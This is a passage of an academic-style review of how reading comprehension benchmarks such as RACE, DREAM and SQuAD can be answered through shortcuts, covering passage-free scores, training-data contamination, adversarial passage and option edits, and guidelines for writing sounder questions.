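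These scores suggest a stricter correction for guessing. The usual formula assumes that a reader who doesn't know the answer has a one-in-*n* chance. Exam boards that use item response theory, a family of statistical models of test answers, don't have to assume this. As Säuberli and colleagues explain, a common version estimates a guessing parameter *c* for each question from pupils' answers. A pupil's chance of success is *c* + (1 − *c*) × *s*, where *s* rises from 0 to 1 with ability, so *c* is the chance of a pupil for whom the question is much too hard. If accuracy without passages, *g*, stands in for the average of *c*, the correction becomes

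*k* = (*a* − *g*)/(1 − *g*).

Under the stricter correction, ELECTRA's 85.0% on RACE++ corresponds to reading the answer out of the passage for 65% of questions, compared with 80% under the usual correction. For DREAM the figure falls only from 79% to 74%. The stricter correction assumes that the passage helps as often on questions the model could have guessed as on those it couldn't, which may not be true.

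Raina and colleagues also measured how much of a passage the model needs by showing the version trained on whole items only the first part of each passage, in steps of 10%. On RACE++, Cosmos QA and ReClor, accuracy rose roughly in a straight line as the model saw more of the passage. They inferred that the information needed for the answers is spread evenly through the text.

A straight line can arise even when each question needs only one part of the passage. If the evidence for each question is in one place, equally likely to be anywhere, a reader who sees the first share *τ* of the passage has the evidence for a share *τ* of the questions. If a question needs evidence from two unrelated places, the reader has both with probability *τ*², so half of the passage is enough for only a quarter of such questions, and the curve starts slowly and steepens. The near-straight line for RACE++ therefore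 fits questions whose evidence is in one place, perhaps in two or three neighbouring sentences. DREAM's curve did start slowly, and Raina and colleagues suggest that its evidence is more scattered. Another possible reason is that the last turns of a dialogue often settle what the speakers have been discussing.

Scores on the speeches followed a third pattern, rising steeply and then leveling off. The model scored 64.5% with the first 20% of the transcript, almost as high as with all the text it could read, and 52.5% with the last 20%. Speakers evidently tend to announce their side early. There were only 200 speeches, so each score has a margin of error of almost seven points. The model could also read only about the first half of an average speech.

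### The dispute over the SAT

Researchers in educational testing argued about this problem long before anyone tested language models. In *Answering reading comprehension items without passages on the SAT*, Katz, Lautenschlager and colleagues (1990) ran two experiments in which 197 college students answered multiple-choice questions from the reading section of the SAT, an American university admission test. Without the passages, students still scored well above chance, and those who did better tended to have higher verbal SAT scores. Questions that were hard with the passage also tended to be hard without it. Katz and colleagues concluded that the section depends substantially on abilities unrelated to understanding the passages.

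*An Improved Measure Of Reading Skill* (Sorrells and Britton, 1997) summarizes follow-up work by members of the same group, in which students without passages preferred the keyed answer to the distractors on more than 60% of the questions. The group also found that on 25% of SAT items, other questions or options gave away information that helped with the answer.

Freedle and Kostin (1994) defended the test in *Can Multiple-Choice Reading Tests Be Construct-Valid?* A test has construct validity if it measures what it is supposed to measure. Freedle and Kostin argued that if pupils ignored the passages, a question's difficulty should depend on the wording of the question and options, not on the passage. They described reading questions from the SAT and other admission tests with 65 variables, 46 about the passage and 19 about the question, and used regression to predict each question's difficulty.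 The passage variables accounted for a large part of the variation in difficulty, sometimes more than half, and the question variables for little.

Katz's group replied in *The SAT Reading Task in Question*, maintaining that the test had a serious flaw. Katz's experiments show how well people can do without the passage, while the regressions show that people who have the passage are affected by it. Both can be true, just as a model may be able to answer from the options alone and still use the passage when it has one. Neither side measured how many points pupils in a real exam get from using the passage and how many from answering without it.

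The disagreement was also about how people answer questions without the passages. Powers and Wilson (1993), in *Passage Dependence of the New SAT Reading Comprehension Questions*, asked able pupils at eight schools how they did it. The pupils' two most common strategies were choosing answers consistent with the other questions in the set and working out the theme of the missing passage from all the questions and answers together. These strategies also succeeded more often than the others. According to Viadero (1994), in *Testing Column*, Powers and Wilson compared 350 pupils without passages with 10,000 who had them, and the share of correct answers differed by up to 21 percentage points on some questions.

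In *Construct Validity of the Scholastic Assessment Test* (1996), Freedle and Kostin used this to defend the SAT. They found that people without a passage guess better when it has more questions attached, because they can pool the clues. They argued that looking for a theme that makes sense of all the questions is much like what a reader does with a real passage, which would explain why the same people do well with and without it. The dispute continued with *Answering Reading Comprehension Items without the Passages on the SAT–I*, which reports that people without passages still did much better than chance after the SAT was revised in 1994, and classes more than 60% of the revised test's questions as flawed.

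Combining clues from different questions on a passage can't explain ELECTRA's 57.3% on RACE++, because the model sees one question at a time. Pupils taking the original exams could have combined clues, since RACE has an average of 3.5 questions per passage. A language model that receives all the questions on a passage in one prompt could do the same. This is no longer possible on the SAT, because the digital version pairs each short passage with a single question, according to College Board's *Do Changes in SAT Reading Passage Length Change Student Performance?* (2026).

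### Whether models have seen the questions before

RACE came from free public websites, and DREAM from exams and practice papers that also circulate online. Language models train on enormous collections of web pages, so their training text may include some of the items, a problem researchers call contamination. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021) distinguishes training text that contains only a test's inputs, such as its passages, from text that contains both the inputs and the answers. If the answers are included, the test is unsuitable for measuring the model. Contamination with inputs alone is less serious, but repeated training on a passage may make questions about it easier for a model to answer.

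Two studies report how much of RACE overlaps with training data, but their figures aren't directly comparable because they define overlap differently. *GLaM* (2021), a paper on a Google language model trained on 1.6 trillion tokens, counts an item as overlapping if any run of words of a set length also appears in the training data. By this measure, 2,552 of the 3,451 high-school development questions (74%) overlap, as do 838 of the 1,436 middle-school ones (58%). *What's In My Big Data?* (2023) uses a much stricter definition, requiring all the parts of a test item to appear in a single document. Across four large training collections, between 0.00% and 0.28% of RACE test items met this definition. The highest share, in a collection called RedPajama, is about 14 of 4,934 questions.

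The gap makes sense if many of RACE's passages are on the web without the questions. Teachers often adapt news reports and well-known stories, and a single shared run of words counts as an overlap in the *GLaM* count. By the same measure, 7,353 of the 7,354 questions in QuAC, a benchmark with passages from Wikipedia, have an overlap. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, reports that for QuAC and two other reading benchmarks the training data contained the source passages but not the question-answer pairs. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) audited twelve benchmarks and found almost no overlap with the training text in nine. In the other three, the overlap was also in the passages and not the answers.

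The 0.28% nevertheless probably underestimates how many of the questions were in current models' training data. The search finds only exact matches, so it misses copies with small differences, such as a blank printed another way in an incomplete sentence. The four collections date from 2023 or earlier and consist mostly of English pages, whereas the exam websites are Chinese. Models trained on more Chinese text, including several of the best scorers on RACE in 2026, may have had more of the questions in their training data. Their developers have not published comparable counts for RACE, and no contamination study appears to name DREAM.

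A model doesn't necessarily remember a question that was in its training data. A common test for memory is to reword the questions and see whether accuracy falls. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) applies this test to MMLU, a benchmark of academic subjects. Most of the six models lost accuracy as the wording moved further from the original, and the average loss reached 20 points in law and ethics. Rewording can also make a question harder to understand, so the loss may not all be due to memory. No comparable results appear to be public for RACE or DREAM.

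Passage-free scores on these two tests for the language models of 2025 and 2026 don't seem to have been published, although anyone with access to a model could get them by deleting the passages from the prompt. The scores could well be higher than ELECTRA's 57.3%, since the newer models have far more general knowledge. They could also be lower, because ELECTRA had more than 100,000 training questions to learn exam writers' habits from. A high score wouldn't show whether the model used general knowledge or remembered the answers. Researchers would need new questions of the same kind that the model can't have seen to tell the two apart.

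### When knowledge belongs in a reading test

Sorrells and Britton list prior knowledge as the first problem with multiple-choice reading tests. A reader who knows enough about the subject may not need the text at all, so the score mixes knowledge with reading skill. They also present the opposing view that understanding a text means connecting it with what one already knows, so a test that removed all use of knowledge would no longer measure comprehension. The obvious remedies have drawbacks. Testing knowledge beforehand can alert people to the passage's subject, and passages on obscure subjects make the test unlike ordinary reading.

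Some exam writers ask for background knowledge on purpose. In *Does the text matter in a multiple choice test of comprehension?*, Freedle and Kostin identified 35 questions that require it, out of 337 from the listening part of TOEFL, an English test for foreign students. One asks who is giving the lecture. The speaker usually doesn't say, so the listener has to recognise from the talk what sort of person would give it.

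The TOEFL question is fair because knowing what professors or tour guides talk about doesn't help someone who hasn't heard the talk. DREAM's question about the man's birthday is also fair, because answering it requires the dialogue as well as the date of Christmas. Sun and colleagues judged that a third of DREAM's questions need commonsense knowledge, yet ELECTRA did poorly on DREAM without the dialogues. The question about the first postage stamp can be answered from knowledge without the passage, so a correct answer is no evidence that a pupil or program understood the text.

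Liusie and colleagues' second measure captures this distinction fairly well. It is high for questions that need both the passage and outside knowledge, and low for questions that can be answered from outside knowledge alone. However, it depends on the reader. The passage about Rowland Hill may add nothing for a British adult but a great deal for a Chinese teenager, so a question can work well in the exam a teacher wrote it for and badly as a test of a language model.

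Cosmos QA's questions about unstated causes are supposed to draw on knowledge of everyday life. But ELECTRA's score of 68.5% without the passages is still a problem, because it means the usual explanation of an event is very often the answer marked correct. Noticing when a story departs from the usual course of events is a harder skill, and a reader who relies on knowledge alone will get the questions that depend on it wrong.

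## Re-testing with altered passages and options

Removing the passage or the question shows what a model can do without them. To see how it handles a complete item, researchers alter the item and ask again. In an adversarial re-test, they choose a change that should mislead a model but not a person, so the correct answer stays the same. The model still has all the information it needs, so the warning sign is a wrong answer, rather than a right answer as in the removal experiments, where necessary information was missing.

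### An extra sentence in SQuAD

Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, introduced the method with 1,000 questions from SQuAD. Their procedure, AddSent, produces a sentence that looks like an answer to the question but is about something else, and adds it to the end of the passage:

1. Change the meaning of the question by swapping names, numbers and adjectives. "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?" becomes a question about NBC and foreign distribution.
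2. Pick a false answer of the same type as the real one from a fixed list, here "Central Park".
3. Combine the two into a statement: "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution."
4. Have crowd workers correct the grammar, and have others discard any sentence that is still ungrammatical or that contradicts the correct answer.

If several versions of the sentence survive, AddSent tries each one on the model and keeps the one that does the most damage.

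A group of BiDAF models correctly answered "John Elway" to a SQuAD question about which quarterback was 38 years old in Super Bowl XXXIII. After Jia and Liang added the sentence "Quarterback Jeff Dean had jersey number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV" to the passage, the models answered "Jeff Dean".

Across sixteen published models, the average F1 score fell from 75.4 to 36.4. People's score also fell, from 92.6 to 79.5, but it was based on the worst of up to five attempts, so any careless mistake counted against them. The fairer comparison adds one randomly chosen sentence. People then scored 89.2, about three points below their original score, while the sixteen models averaged 46.6, almost 29 points below theirs.

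The errors suggest that the models were matching words. When one of the four main models answered wrongly, it took its answer from the added sentence 96.6% of the time. Among the questions the BiDAF group still got right after the sentence was added, 41.5% shared a run of four words with the original passage, compared with 21.0% of those it got wrong.

Jia and Liang use the term overstability for the problem they found in the reading models they tested, which treated a sentence as if it meant the same after a different name or date had changed its meaning. They contrast this with the better-known oversensitivity of image classifiers, which may change their answer after a change to the picture that no person would notice.

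In another test, a search program could add any ten words, grammatical or not, and the average score of the four main models fell to 6.7. The program tuned the words to each model. The Match-LSTM network scored 7.6 with words tuned against it but 58.4 with words tuned against BiDAF. The low scores therefore mostly reflect how thoroughly the program searched for each model's weak points.

### Scrambled words in RACE and DREAM

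In 2019, Si and colleagues adapted the idea to multiple-choice tests, in the same study in which they trained BERT on shuffled and partial items. This time they trained BERT-large normally and altered only the test items. The added text was deliberately unreadable, so that it could not make a wrong option true. For the edit to the passage, they

1. joined the question and all its distractors into one string,
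2. shuffled the words,
3. divided the minimum edit distance between the shuffled and original strings by the string's length, and reshuffled if the result was below a set threshold,
4. reshuffled if any distractor still appeared intact, and
5. added the string to the end of the passage.

One MCScript passage is about someone who gets up at 7:00. The question is what time they wake up, and the options are "9:00 am" and "seven o'clock". The edit adds "time in they 00 the wake What am morning up: 9?" to the passage. A person learns nothing from the string, but it contains every piece of the wrong option.

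The other edits change only the distractors. Si and colleagues took a random sentence from the passage, or the correct answer, and either added it to each distractor or replaced the distractor with it. In most versions they then shuffled the words. In the RACE item about why Jenny stays at home, one distractor became a scrambled sentence about her husband that includes the words "is very He after a tired often day".

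| Change to the test items | MCTest (larger set) | RACE-M | RACE-H | MCScript | DREAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.3% | 75.6% | 64.7% | 87.7% | 62.8% |
| Scrambled question and distractors added to the passage | 31.6% | 41.0% | 34.5% | 36.2% | 42.0% |
| Passage sentence added to each distractor, scrambled | 43.4% | 58.8% | 50.3% | 29.9% | 59.3% |
| Scrambled passage sentence in place of each distractor | 36.7% | 48.3% | 43.3% | 14.5% | 30.6% |
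| Keyed answer added to each distractor, scrambled | 66.2% | 65.1% | 50.0% | 75.4% | 76.1% |
| Keyed answer added to each distractor, readable | 38.5% | 60.1% | 43.6% | 79.2% | 47.9% |
| Scrambled keyed answer in place of each distractor | 63.6% | 49.1% | 44.1% | 55.6% | 41.2% |
| Chance level | 25.0% | 25.0% | 25.0% | 50.0% | 33.3% |

Si and colleagues report these losses as relative falls, (*a* − *b*)/*a*, where *a* is the accuracy before the change and *b* the accuracy after it. Scrambled text in the passage lowered BERT's accuracy by 46.7% on RACE-H and 33.1% on DREAM, or 30.2 and 20.8 percentage points. The fall on DREAM is smaller, but DREAM also has a higher chance level. After correction for guessing, BERT's final score is about 13% on both tests.

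Scores are lowest when distractors are replaced with scrambled sentences from the passage. On MCScript, which has two options per question, BERT's accuracy was 14.5%, so it chose the scrambled sentence over the correct answer 85.5% of the time. Random guessing would have scored about 50%. BERT presumably favored the scrambled sentences because all their words occur in the passage.

In one case from MCScript2.0, a later version of that test, Si and colleagues built up a scrambled distractor one word at a time. The question, which is badly worded, asks when someone brought a total of $38.25. With an empty distractor, BERT gave the correct answer a probability of 0.893. Adding the word "number" cut the probability from 0.794 to 0.458, perhaps because the question contains a number. After the last word was added, it was 0.099.

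### The edit that raised BERT's score

One edit to DREAM raised BERT's accuracy from 62.8% to 76.1%. Each distractor now contained its own words and those of the keyed answer, in scrambled order. A program that counts words shared with the dialogue would have scored no better than chance on these options, because every distractor shared at least as many words with the dialogue as the keyed answer did.

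Two comparisons suggest what BERT was using instead. When each distractor was only a scrambled copy of the keyed answer, BERT scored 41.2%, so the words of the original distractors must have helped it recognise wrong options. When Si and colleagues kept those words but left everything in readable order, BERT scored 47.9%, so the scrambling also helped. This is hard to reconcile with their conclusion that BERT cannot detect correct word order.

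DREAM's ordinary distractors drew BERT away from the keyed answer in 37% of questions, while the nonsense options did so in only 24%. That is still a poor result, because the keyed answer was the only option in readable English. Replacing the distractors with nonsense lowered accuracy on RACE-H by almost 15 points, so the effect of this edit depends on the test as well as the model.

### AdvRACE's four edits

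In 2021, Si and colleagues built AdvRACE, four altered copies of RACE's 4,934 test questions that people should still be able to read and answer. In one item, a boy called Everett meets a town councillor, Mr Hanson, to discuss turning a neglected site into a skateboard park. The question asks what Everett was trying to persuade Mr Hanson to do. The correct answer is "provide money for a skateboard park", and the wrong options are to beautify the neighbourhood, build an art centre for children, and cut the area of the parking lot.

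- **Added sentences.** The program changes the question's meaning by replacing words with similar ones or opposites, joins a distractor to the result, and inserts the sentence at a random place in the passage. It does this twice with different distractors. One sentence in the Everett passage is "Larkin was trying to dissuade Mr. Lyons to beautify the neighbourhood".
- **Swapped letters.** The program swaps two neighbouring letters inside important words, so that "parking" becomes "pakring" and "Hanson" becomes "Hasnon". This affects 7.1% of the words.
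- **Copied distractors.** A model picks out stretches of the passage that look like answers to the question, and three of these replace the distractors. Everett's new distractors are "build the ramps", "provide", and "repair the fence, it will be a great place for a skateboard park".
- **Generated distractors.** A language model called UniLM reads the passage and the question and produces new distractors, such as "buy the old school".

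The team fine-tuned four models on the ordinary RACE training questions and tested them on all the sets. Professional annotators answered 50 questions from each set.

| Test set | BERT | XLNet | RoBERTa | ALBERT | Annotators |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original RACE | 68.5% | 79.9% | 83.7% | 86.0% | 100.0% |
| Added sentences | 25.5% | 54.1% | 62.3% | 69.2% | 89.8% |
| Swapped letters | 48.8% | 63.4% | 69.4% | 73.0% | 94.0% |
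| Copied distractors | 32.9% | 44.0% | 48.8% | 52.0% | 95.9% |
| Generated distractors | 56.3% | 64.7% | 68.9% | 70.9% | 93.9% |

Si and colleagues again quote relative falls, and conclude from them that better models are generally less affected. In percentage points, this holds for the added sentences, where BERT lost 43.0 points and ALBERT 16.8, and for the swapped letters, where BERT lost 19.7 and ALBERT 13.0. It does not hold for the distractors. With copied distractors, the relative falls were 52.0% for BERT and 39.5% for ALBERT, but all four models lost between 34.0 and 35.9 points. With generated distractors, BERT lost 12.2 points and the three better models each lost about 15.

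### When every wrong option is a copy

In an ordinary RACE question, sharing words with the passage is weak evidence that an option is correct. The sliding window relies on this overlap and scores about seven points above chance. Copying all three wrong options word for word from the passage makes overlap evidence against an option, because the correct answer is reworded in 87.0% of questions.

Consider a program that always prefers a copied option. If the keyed answer is reworded, the program is bound to choose a distractor. If the keyed answer is itself copied, all four options are copies and the program has to guess. Its expected score is

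0.130 × 1/4 + 0.870 × 0 = 3.3%.

The four models scored between 32.9% and 52.0%, so they were not following this rule. But they scored 34 to 36 points lower than they ordinarily did on the same passages, questions and keyed answers, so copied wording evidently influenced their choices a good deal.

The DREAM results left open whether closely matching distractors themselves mislead programs or merely tend to accompany the hardest questions. AdvRACE changes the distractors but keeps the questions, so on RACE at least, the distractors themselves cause much of the drop in accuracy.

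The program that picked the copied distractors also selected for plausibility. The generated distractors are plausible too, but they don't necessarily repeat the passage word for word, and they lower the models' scores by only 12 to 15 points. Much of the extra drop with copied distractors is therefore probably due to the copying, though the generated distractors may be weaker in other ways.

### What models learned from altered training questions

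Training a model on altered passages may help little when the alteration changes. When Jia and Liang retrained BiDAF on passages with an added sentence, its score on such passages rose from 34.8 to 70.4. But when they put the added sentence at the start of the passage instead of the end and used a different list of false answers, the retrained model scored 39.2, compared with 34.3 for the original model. It had apparently learned to ignore the last sentence and reject the false answers on the first list.

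The AdvRACE team altered a random quarter of RACE's training questions in one of the four ways, added the altered versions to the ordinary training questions, and retrained RoBERTa. They also trained a version with all four kinds of altered question.

| Test set | Ordinary training | Plus the same kind of edit | Plus all four kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original RACE | 83.7% | – | 81.0% |
| Added sentences | 62.3% | 88.0% | 88.0% |
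| Swapped letters | 69.4% | 74.1% | 75.4% |
| Copied distractors | 48.8% | 89.4% | 89.9% |
| Generated distractors | 68.9% | 86.5% | 87.8% |

Training on one kind of edit usually lowered scores on the other kinds. The main exception was training on copied distractors, which also raised accuracy to 76.2% on added sentences and 73.3% on generated distractors.

On three of the four altered sets, the retrained models scored higher than RoBERTa had on the original questions. The edits were meant to make the test harder but made it easier, which suggests that they introduced new artefacts. The exception was the set with swapped letters, where retraining recovered only about five points. Spelling mistakes don't indicate which option is correct.

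To check the new distractors for artefacts, Si and colleagues trained and tested RoBERTa on the options alone. It scored 39.8% on the original options, 73.8% with copied distractors, and 83.7% with generated ones. The last figure happens to equal its score on ordinary RACE with the passages and questions included. A teacher wrote the keyed answer and a program produced the other three options, so a model trained on enough examples can tell the answer from the distractors by style. RoBERTa's ordinary training included no such examples, which is why the same distractors misled it at first.

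The two added sentences contain a different giveaway, since each repeats most of the question and ends with a wrong option. A model that learns to reject any option it finds in such a sentence can rule out two of the four and guess between the rest, which gives 50% without understanding the passage. To test for this, the team inserted the question followed by the correct answer into each passage. This should make the item easier, and RoBERTa with ordinary training scored 95.8%. The version trained on added sentences scored 19.7% and the version trained on all four edits scored 11.3%, both below the 25% chance level. These models had learned to reject an option because the passage stated it plainly, which takes no more understanding than accepting it for that reason.

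### Whether the altered questions are fair

An adversarial re-test is valid only if the correct answer survives the change. Machine paraphrasing shows how easily it does not. Si and colleagues also tried rewriting the sentences of RACE passages with a paraphrasing program, and annotators judged 15 of 50 sampled items unanswerable, 13 of them because key information was missing. Suppose 30% of the items are unanswerable, a model guesses on those, and it does as well as before on the rest. RoBERTa would then score

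0.70 × 83.7% + 0.30 × 25% = 66.1%.

It scored 72.3%, and the other three models also scored higher than this calculation gives for them. The paraphrases lowered every model's score by at least nine points, but the drop doesn't necessarily reveal any weakness, and the team left them out of AdvRACE. The team also dropped a word-replacement edit tuned against RoBERTa, which lowered that model's score by 13 points and the others' by only about five.

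The annotators checked 50 items from each of AdvRACE's four sets and judged 49 or 50 of them valid (98% to 100%). Human accuracy of 95.9% on copied distractors evidently stands for 47 correct answers to 49 valid questions. That is compatible with a true rate from about 86% to 99%, still far above the best model's 52.0%. The annotators may have been generous. They judged all 50 original questions valid and answered every one correctly, although Lai and colleagues had judged only 94.5% of RACE valid. At that rate, a sample of 50 questions would contain no invalid ones only about 6% of the time.

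Some of the new distractors are arguably correct. In one passage, a boy comes home crying with "zeroes" on his Chinese spelling test. The question asks why he was crying, and the keyed answer is that he failed the Chinese exam. The model chose the copied distractor "“zeroes” on his Chinese spelling test", and the team counted this as an error. Another question asks what patients with rare diseases can do through social networking. The keyed answer is to get emotional comfort, but the model chose the generated distractor "find other people online", which the passage also supports.

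The method of choosing copied distractors makes such cases likely. To avoid picking a second correct answer, the program rejected any stretch of text that shared many words with the keyed answer. But RACE's keyed answers are mostly reworded, so the text they paraphrase can share few words with them and pass the filter. The human check suggests that such items are a minority, but it was too small to estimate their share.

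The scrambled options that Si and colleagues used in 2019 have a different problem. BERT had trained only on distractors in normal English, so it had not learned to reject gibberish. They did not report testing the options on people, although it is hard to imagine anyone choosing them. BERT's failure shows that it was not choosing options for the reasons a person would, but it is weak evidence of how often BERT answers ordinary questions correctly for the wrong reason. Ho and colleagues class both AddSent and AdvRACE as unnatural, meaning that the altered texts would not occur in the real world. They also describe a more natural test, a 2021 study that replaced one of RACE's distractors with an irrelevant option and concluded that models were exploiting statistical patterns in the options.

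### Natural edits and false paragraphs

To test models on realistic alterations, Wu, Schlegel and Batista-Navarro (2025), in *Pay Attention to Real World Perturbations!*, replaced the passages of nine reading benchmarks with later versions of the same Wikipedia paragraphs, and kept only the questions whose answers could still be found. Most edits had little effect. On SQuAD, none of 16 fine-tuned models lost more than about 1.5% of its overall score.

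The team then tested larger language models on the SQuAD questions that the edits had made fine-tuned models fail. GPT-4o fell from 93.2% to 85.9% on one set of 234 questions and from 80.1% to 75.1% on another set of 442. On the first set, Llama 3.1 8B fell from 87.6% to 73.9%, and Qwen2.5-14B from 92.3% to 81.6%.

These drops overstate how fragile the models are in general, because the questions were chosen for having fooled other models. Some of the questions may also be faulty. Annotators checked 210 edited passages that had caused errors in the fine-tuned models and found that 86% still supported the correct answer. If the other 14% is typical of the harder sets, faulty passages could account for all of GPT-4o's drop.

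Across 13 open-weight models, the average relative fall in score was 3.9% on BoolQ and 4.7% on HotpotQA, but 22.2% on DROP, where many questions require counting or arithmetic. Wu and colleagues take this as a sign that the edits impair numerical reasoning. But an edit that corrects a figure or adds an event can also change the right answer to such a question, so part of the fall may come from answer keys that no longer match the edited passages.

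False information written to mislead lowers scores more. In *Seemingly Plausible Distractors in Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2024), GPT-4 had to combine facts from several paragraphs, and its F1 score on 250 questions fell from 91.1 to 77.0 when four plausible fake paragraphs were added. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's report on its language models, includes Jia and Liang's altered SQuAD questions among its tests. Seven years after Jia and Liang's paper, the Llama 3 models still scored substantially lower on adversarial question answering than on the ordinary kind. The newer models that Tao and colleagues tested in 2026 also missed some of the questions that came with complete false trails, though people may find those questions hard too.

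No AdvRACE results appear to be public for any language model from 2025 or 2026.

### Replacing the keyed answer with "none of the others"

Another edit removes the keyed answer. Sánchez Salido, Gonzalo and Marco (2025), in *None of the Others*, replaced it with "None of the other answers", which then becomes correct. A model can no longer recognise the right option and has to reject all the rest. They tested this on MMLU and on a private set of Spanish university entrance questions. These are the accuracies on the English versions:

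| Model | MMLU, original | MMLU, altered | Entrance questions, original | Entrance questions, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 89% | 65% | 92% | 77% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86% | 40% | 87% | 53% |
| GPT-4o | 84% | 58% | 85% | 69% |
| DeepSeek-R1-70B | 72% | 60% | 60% | 54% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 66% | 9% | 72% | 14% |

The average relative loss was 57% on MMLU and 50% on the entrance questions. Sánchez Salido and colleagues conclude that the models depend heavily on memory, partly because the losses were smaller on the private questions. But they point out that "none of the others" is usually wrong in ordinary tests. A model that has learned this will avoid the option even when it knows the answer, which is probably why GPT-3.5 Turbo scored below chance.

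A test with passages supports that explanation. *Evaluating the Rationale Understanding of Critical Reasoning in Logical Reading Comprehension* (2023) uses follow-up questions about ReClor items, some with "None of the above choices" as the correct answer. A language model got 32.0% of the "none" questions right. It scored 40.9% when one of the worked examples in its prompt had "none" as the correct answer, and 13.7% without such an example. A worked example can show a model that "none" may be correct, but it can't teach the model to understand a different passage, so much of the difficulty must lie in the format. Nobody appears to have published this test on RACE or DREAM.

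### Reordering the options

The mildest edit reorders the options. This cannot affect BERT or RoBERTa in the experiments on RACE and DREAM, because they score each option separately. A generative language model usually reads all the options in one prompt and answers with a letter, so reordering may change its answer if it favours some letters over others.

Ok, Park and Lee (2026), in *One Bias Score, Two Factors*, tested 41 open-weight models on 12 benchmarks, including RACE's middle-school questions. They asked each question once for every rotation of its options, so that each option appeared once under each letter. The flip rate is the share of questions on which the model's chosen option changes. With *K* options and an average accuracy *A* over all the rotations,

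flip rate ≤ *K*(1 − *A*),

because every question that flips must produce at least one wrong answer among its *K* attempts. A model with 93% accuracy on a four-option test can therefore flip on at most 4 × 0.07 = 28% of the questions. In practice, too, more accurate models flipped much less often (the rank correlation was −0.95).

On the benchmarks with three or more options, a model's accuracy varied by an average of 16.7 points depending on which letter the correct answer had. That average includes models with as few as half a billion parameters, and Ok and colleagues did not test the strongest proprietary models this way. Combining each question's results with those for the reversed option order halved the range to 8.2 points, but partly by making models give the same wrong answer every time.

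The best models no longer seem to have this problem. Ku (2026), in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, tested eight models on the admission test for American law schools, which has five options per question. Shuffling the options of 1,037 questions moved GPT-5's accuracy from 98.8% to 98.7%, and only five of its answers changed between right and wrong. The answers of two small models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, changed on 25% to 30% of the questions, but their overall accuracy did not fall. Even when the order stayed fixed, these two models gave the same answer in all five runs on only 35% to 45% of questions, so most of their changes were probably random.

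Of the 1,037 questions, 404 are on reading passages, and five leading models answered 96.3% to 98.5% of these correctly. The models may have seen these older questions in training, so Ku also used an exam from April 2025, later than any of their training data. GPT-5, Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 Thinking got all 27 of its reading questions right, and DeepSeek-R1 missed one. Memorization can't explain that result, and because the options were shuffled, a preference for certain letters is unlikely to explain the high scores. Shuffling doesn't test for cues in the wording, though, since an option that is longer or more carefully phrased than the others stays that way in any position.

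## Writing questions that shortcuts do not solve

Re-tests reveal shortcuts in existing questions. Several research groups have instead tried to build tests with fewer shortcuts, and one first checked the quality of RACE's questions.

### A language teacher's audit of RACE

EMBRACE, the study that rated RACE-H's test questions by type of inference, also checked them for faults. Zyrianova and colleagues first required that the passage, question and options must be grammatical, the keyed answer must be right, every distractor must be wrong, and the question should not be answerable without reading the passage. They added, from a handbook on test writing, that options should not overlap and should have the same grammatical form and roughly the same length, so that none stands out.

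The analysis excluded 74 of the 3,498 questions because they concerned vocabulary or layout, or belonged to list-like passages. Of the other 3,424, only 200 (5.8%) had no fault in the passage, question or options.

Many of these faults are trivial. In 2,160 questions the only faults were in the passage, and the most common faults were missing spaces (458 questions) and extra spaces (446 questions) around punctuation marks. The study classes these spacing faults as mild and uses "severe" for faults that can stop a reader from understanding something. The severe category is broad, covering ordinary spelling and grammar mistakes as well as missing text, ambiguous questions and overlapping options. Without the severe cases, 1,326 questions (39%) on 466 passages remain.

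The audit has a category for questions that a reader can answer without the passage, because they ask about a well-known fact or because the options give the answer away. The most common fault in the wording of questions, bad punctuation, affected 191, so this category must contain fewer than 200, or under 6% of the total. The success of models that never see the passage would suggest a much larger share. A teacher who judges questions one at a time will notice the question about the first postage stamp, but not a pattern that only shows up across thousands of questions.

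### What the faults mean for scores near the ceiling

The best base models score 93%, so most of the severe faults evidently don't prevent a correct answer. A model that had to guess on the 61% of questions with a severe fault could score at most 54%.

Overlapping options matter more. In 283 questions (8.3%), more than one option is correct. A perfect reader who picked at random between two correct options would lose about four points from these questions alone, which fits the ceiling of 94.2% that Lai and colleagues estimated for RACE-H. The best base model in NVIDIA's reports missed about 70 of 1,045 questions, or 6.7%. Many of those questions may have no single right answer.

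Berzak, Malmaud and Levy (2020), in *STARC*, found a lower ceiling. They asked three crowd workers about each of 648 RACE questions, and for 18.3% of them all three workers said there was not exactly one correct answer. They scored each valid question as 1 and each invalid one as 1 divided by the average number of options the workers accepted. This gives a ceiling of 88.8% for RACE and 86.4% for its high-school part.

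Models have since passed both estimates. Eltahir, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated*, measured 96.3% for Gemini 3.8 Flash on RACE passages with several questions. The crowd workers may have rejected too many questions. Models can also score above 50% on faulty questions by guessing which of two defensible options a teacher had in mind or by remembering the answer key. Above about 90%, a higher RACE score may therefore reflect closer agreement with the key rather than better reading.

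### Giving every option a fixed relation to the text

STARC is a set of rules for writing new questions. Each item has four options, and the writer marks the parts of the passage that they depend on:

- **A** is correct. It rewords information from a marked stretch of text, the critical span.
- **B** is a plausible misunderstanding of the critical span.
- **C** draws on a different stretch, the distractor span, which doesn't answer the question.
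- **D** sounds plausible but has no support in the passage.

One passage is about Bolivia's dispute over coca leaves. It describes the 1961 drugs convention as the framework that governs international drugs policy, and adds that Bolivia has won an exemption so that its indigenous people can chew the leaves. The question asks for the purpose of the convention. The correct answer is A, "Regulating international policy on drugs". B, about whether indigenous people should be allowed to chew coca, is based on a misreading of the sentence that contains the answer. C is about the legal status of Bolivia's constitution, which comes up later in the passage. D, extradition agreements for drug traffickers, is not in the passage.

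The rules also cover cues in the options. Writers should word all four options alike or all four differently, avoid making B the opposite of A, and keep the lengths similar. In OneStopQA, the benchmark that Berzak and colleagues wrote this way, correct answers average 7.2 words and the distractors 6.9 to 8.1. The team also had crowd workers guess the answers before seeing the paragraph, and revised questions that more than 60% of them got right. OneStopQA has 486 questions on 30 *Guardian* articles, with each article written at three levels of difficulty.

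| | RACE | OneStopQA |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, whole items | 82.9% | 86.0% |
| RoBERTa, no passage | 47.1% | 37.2% |
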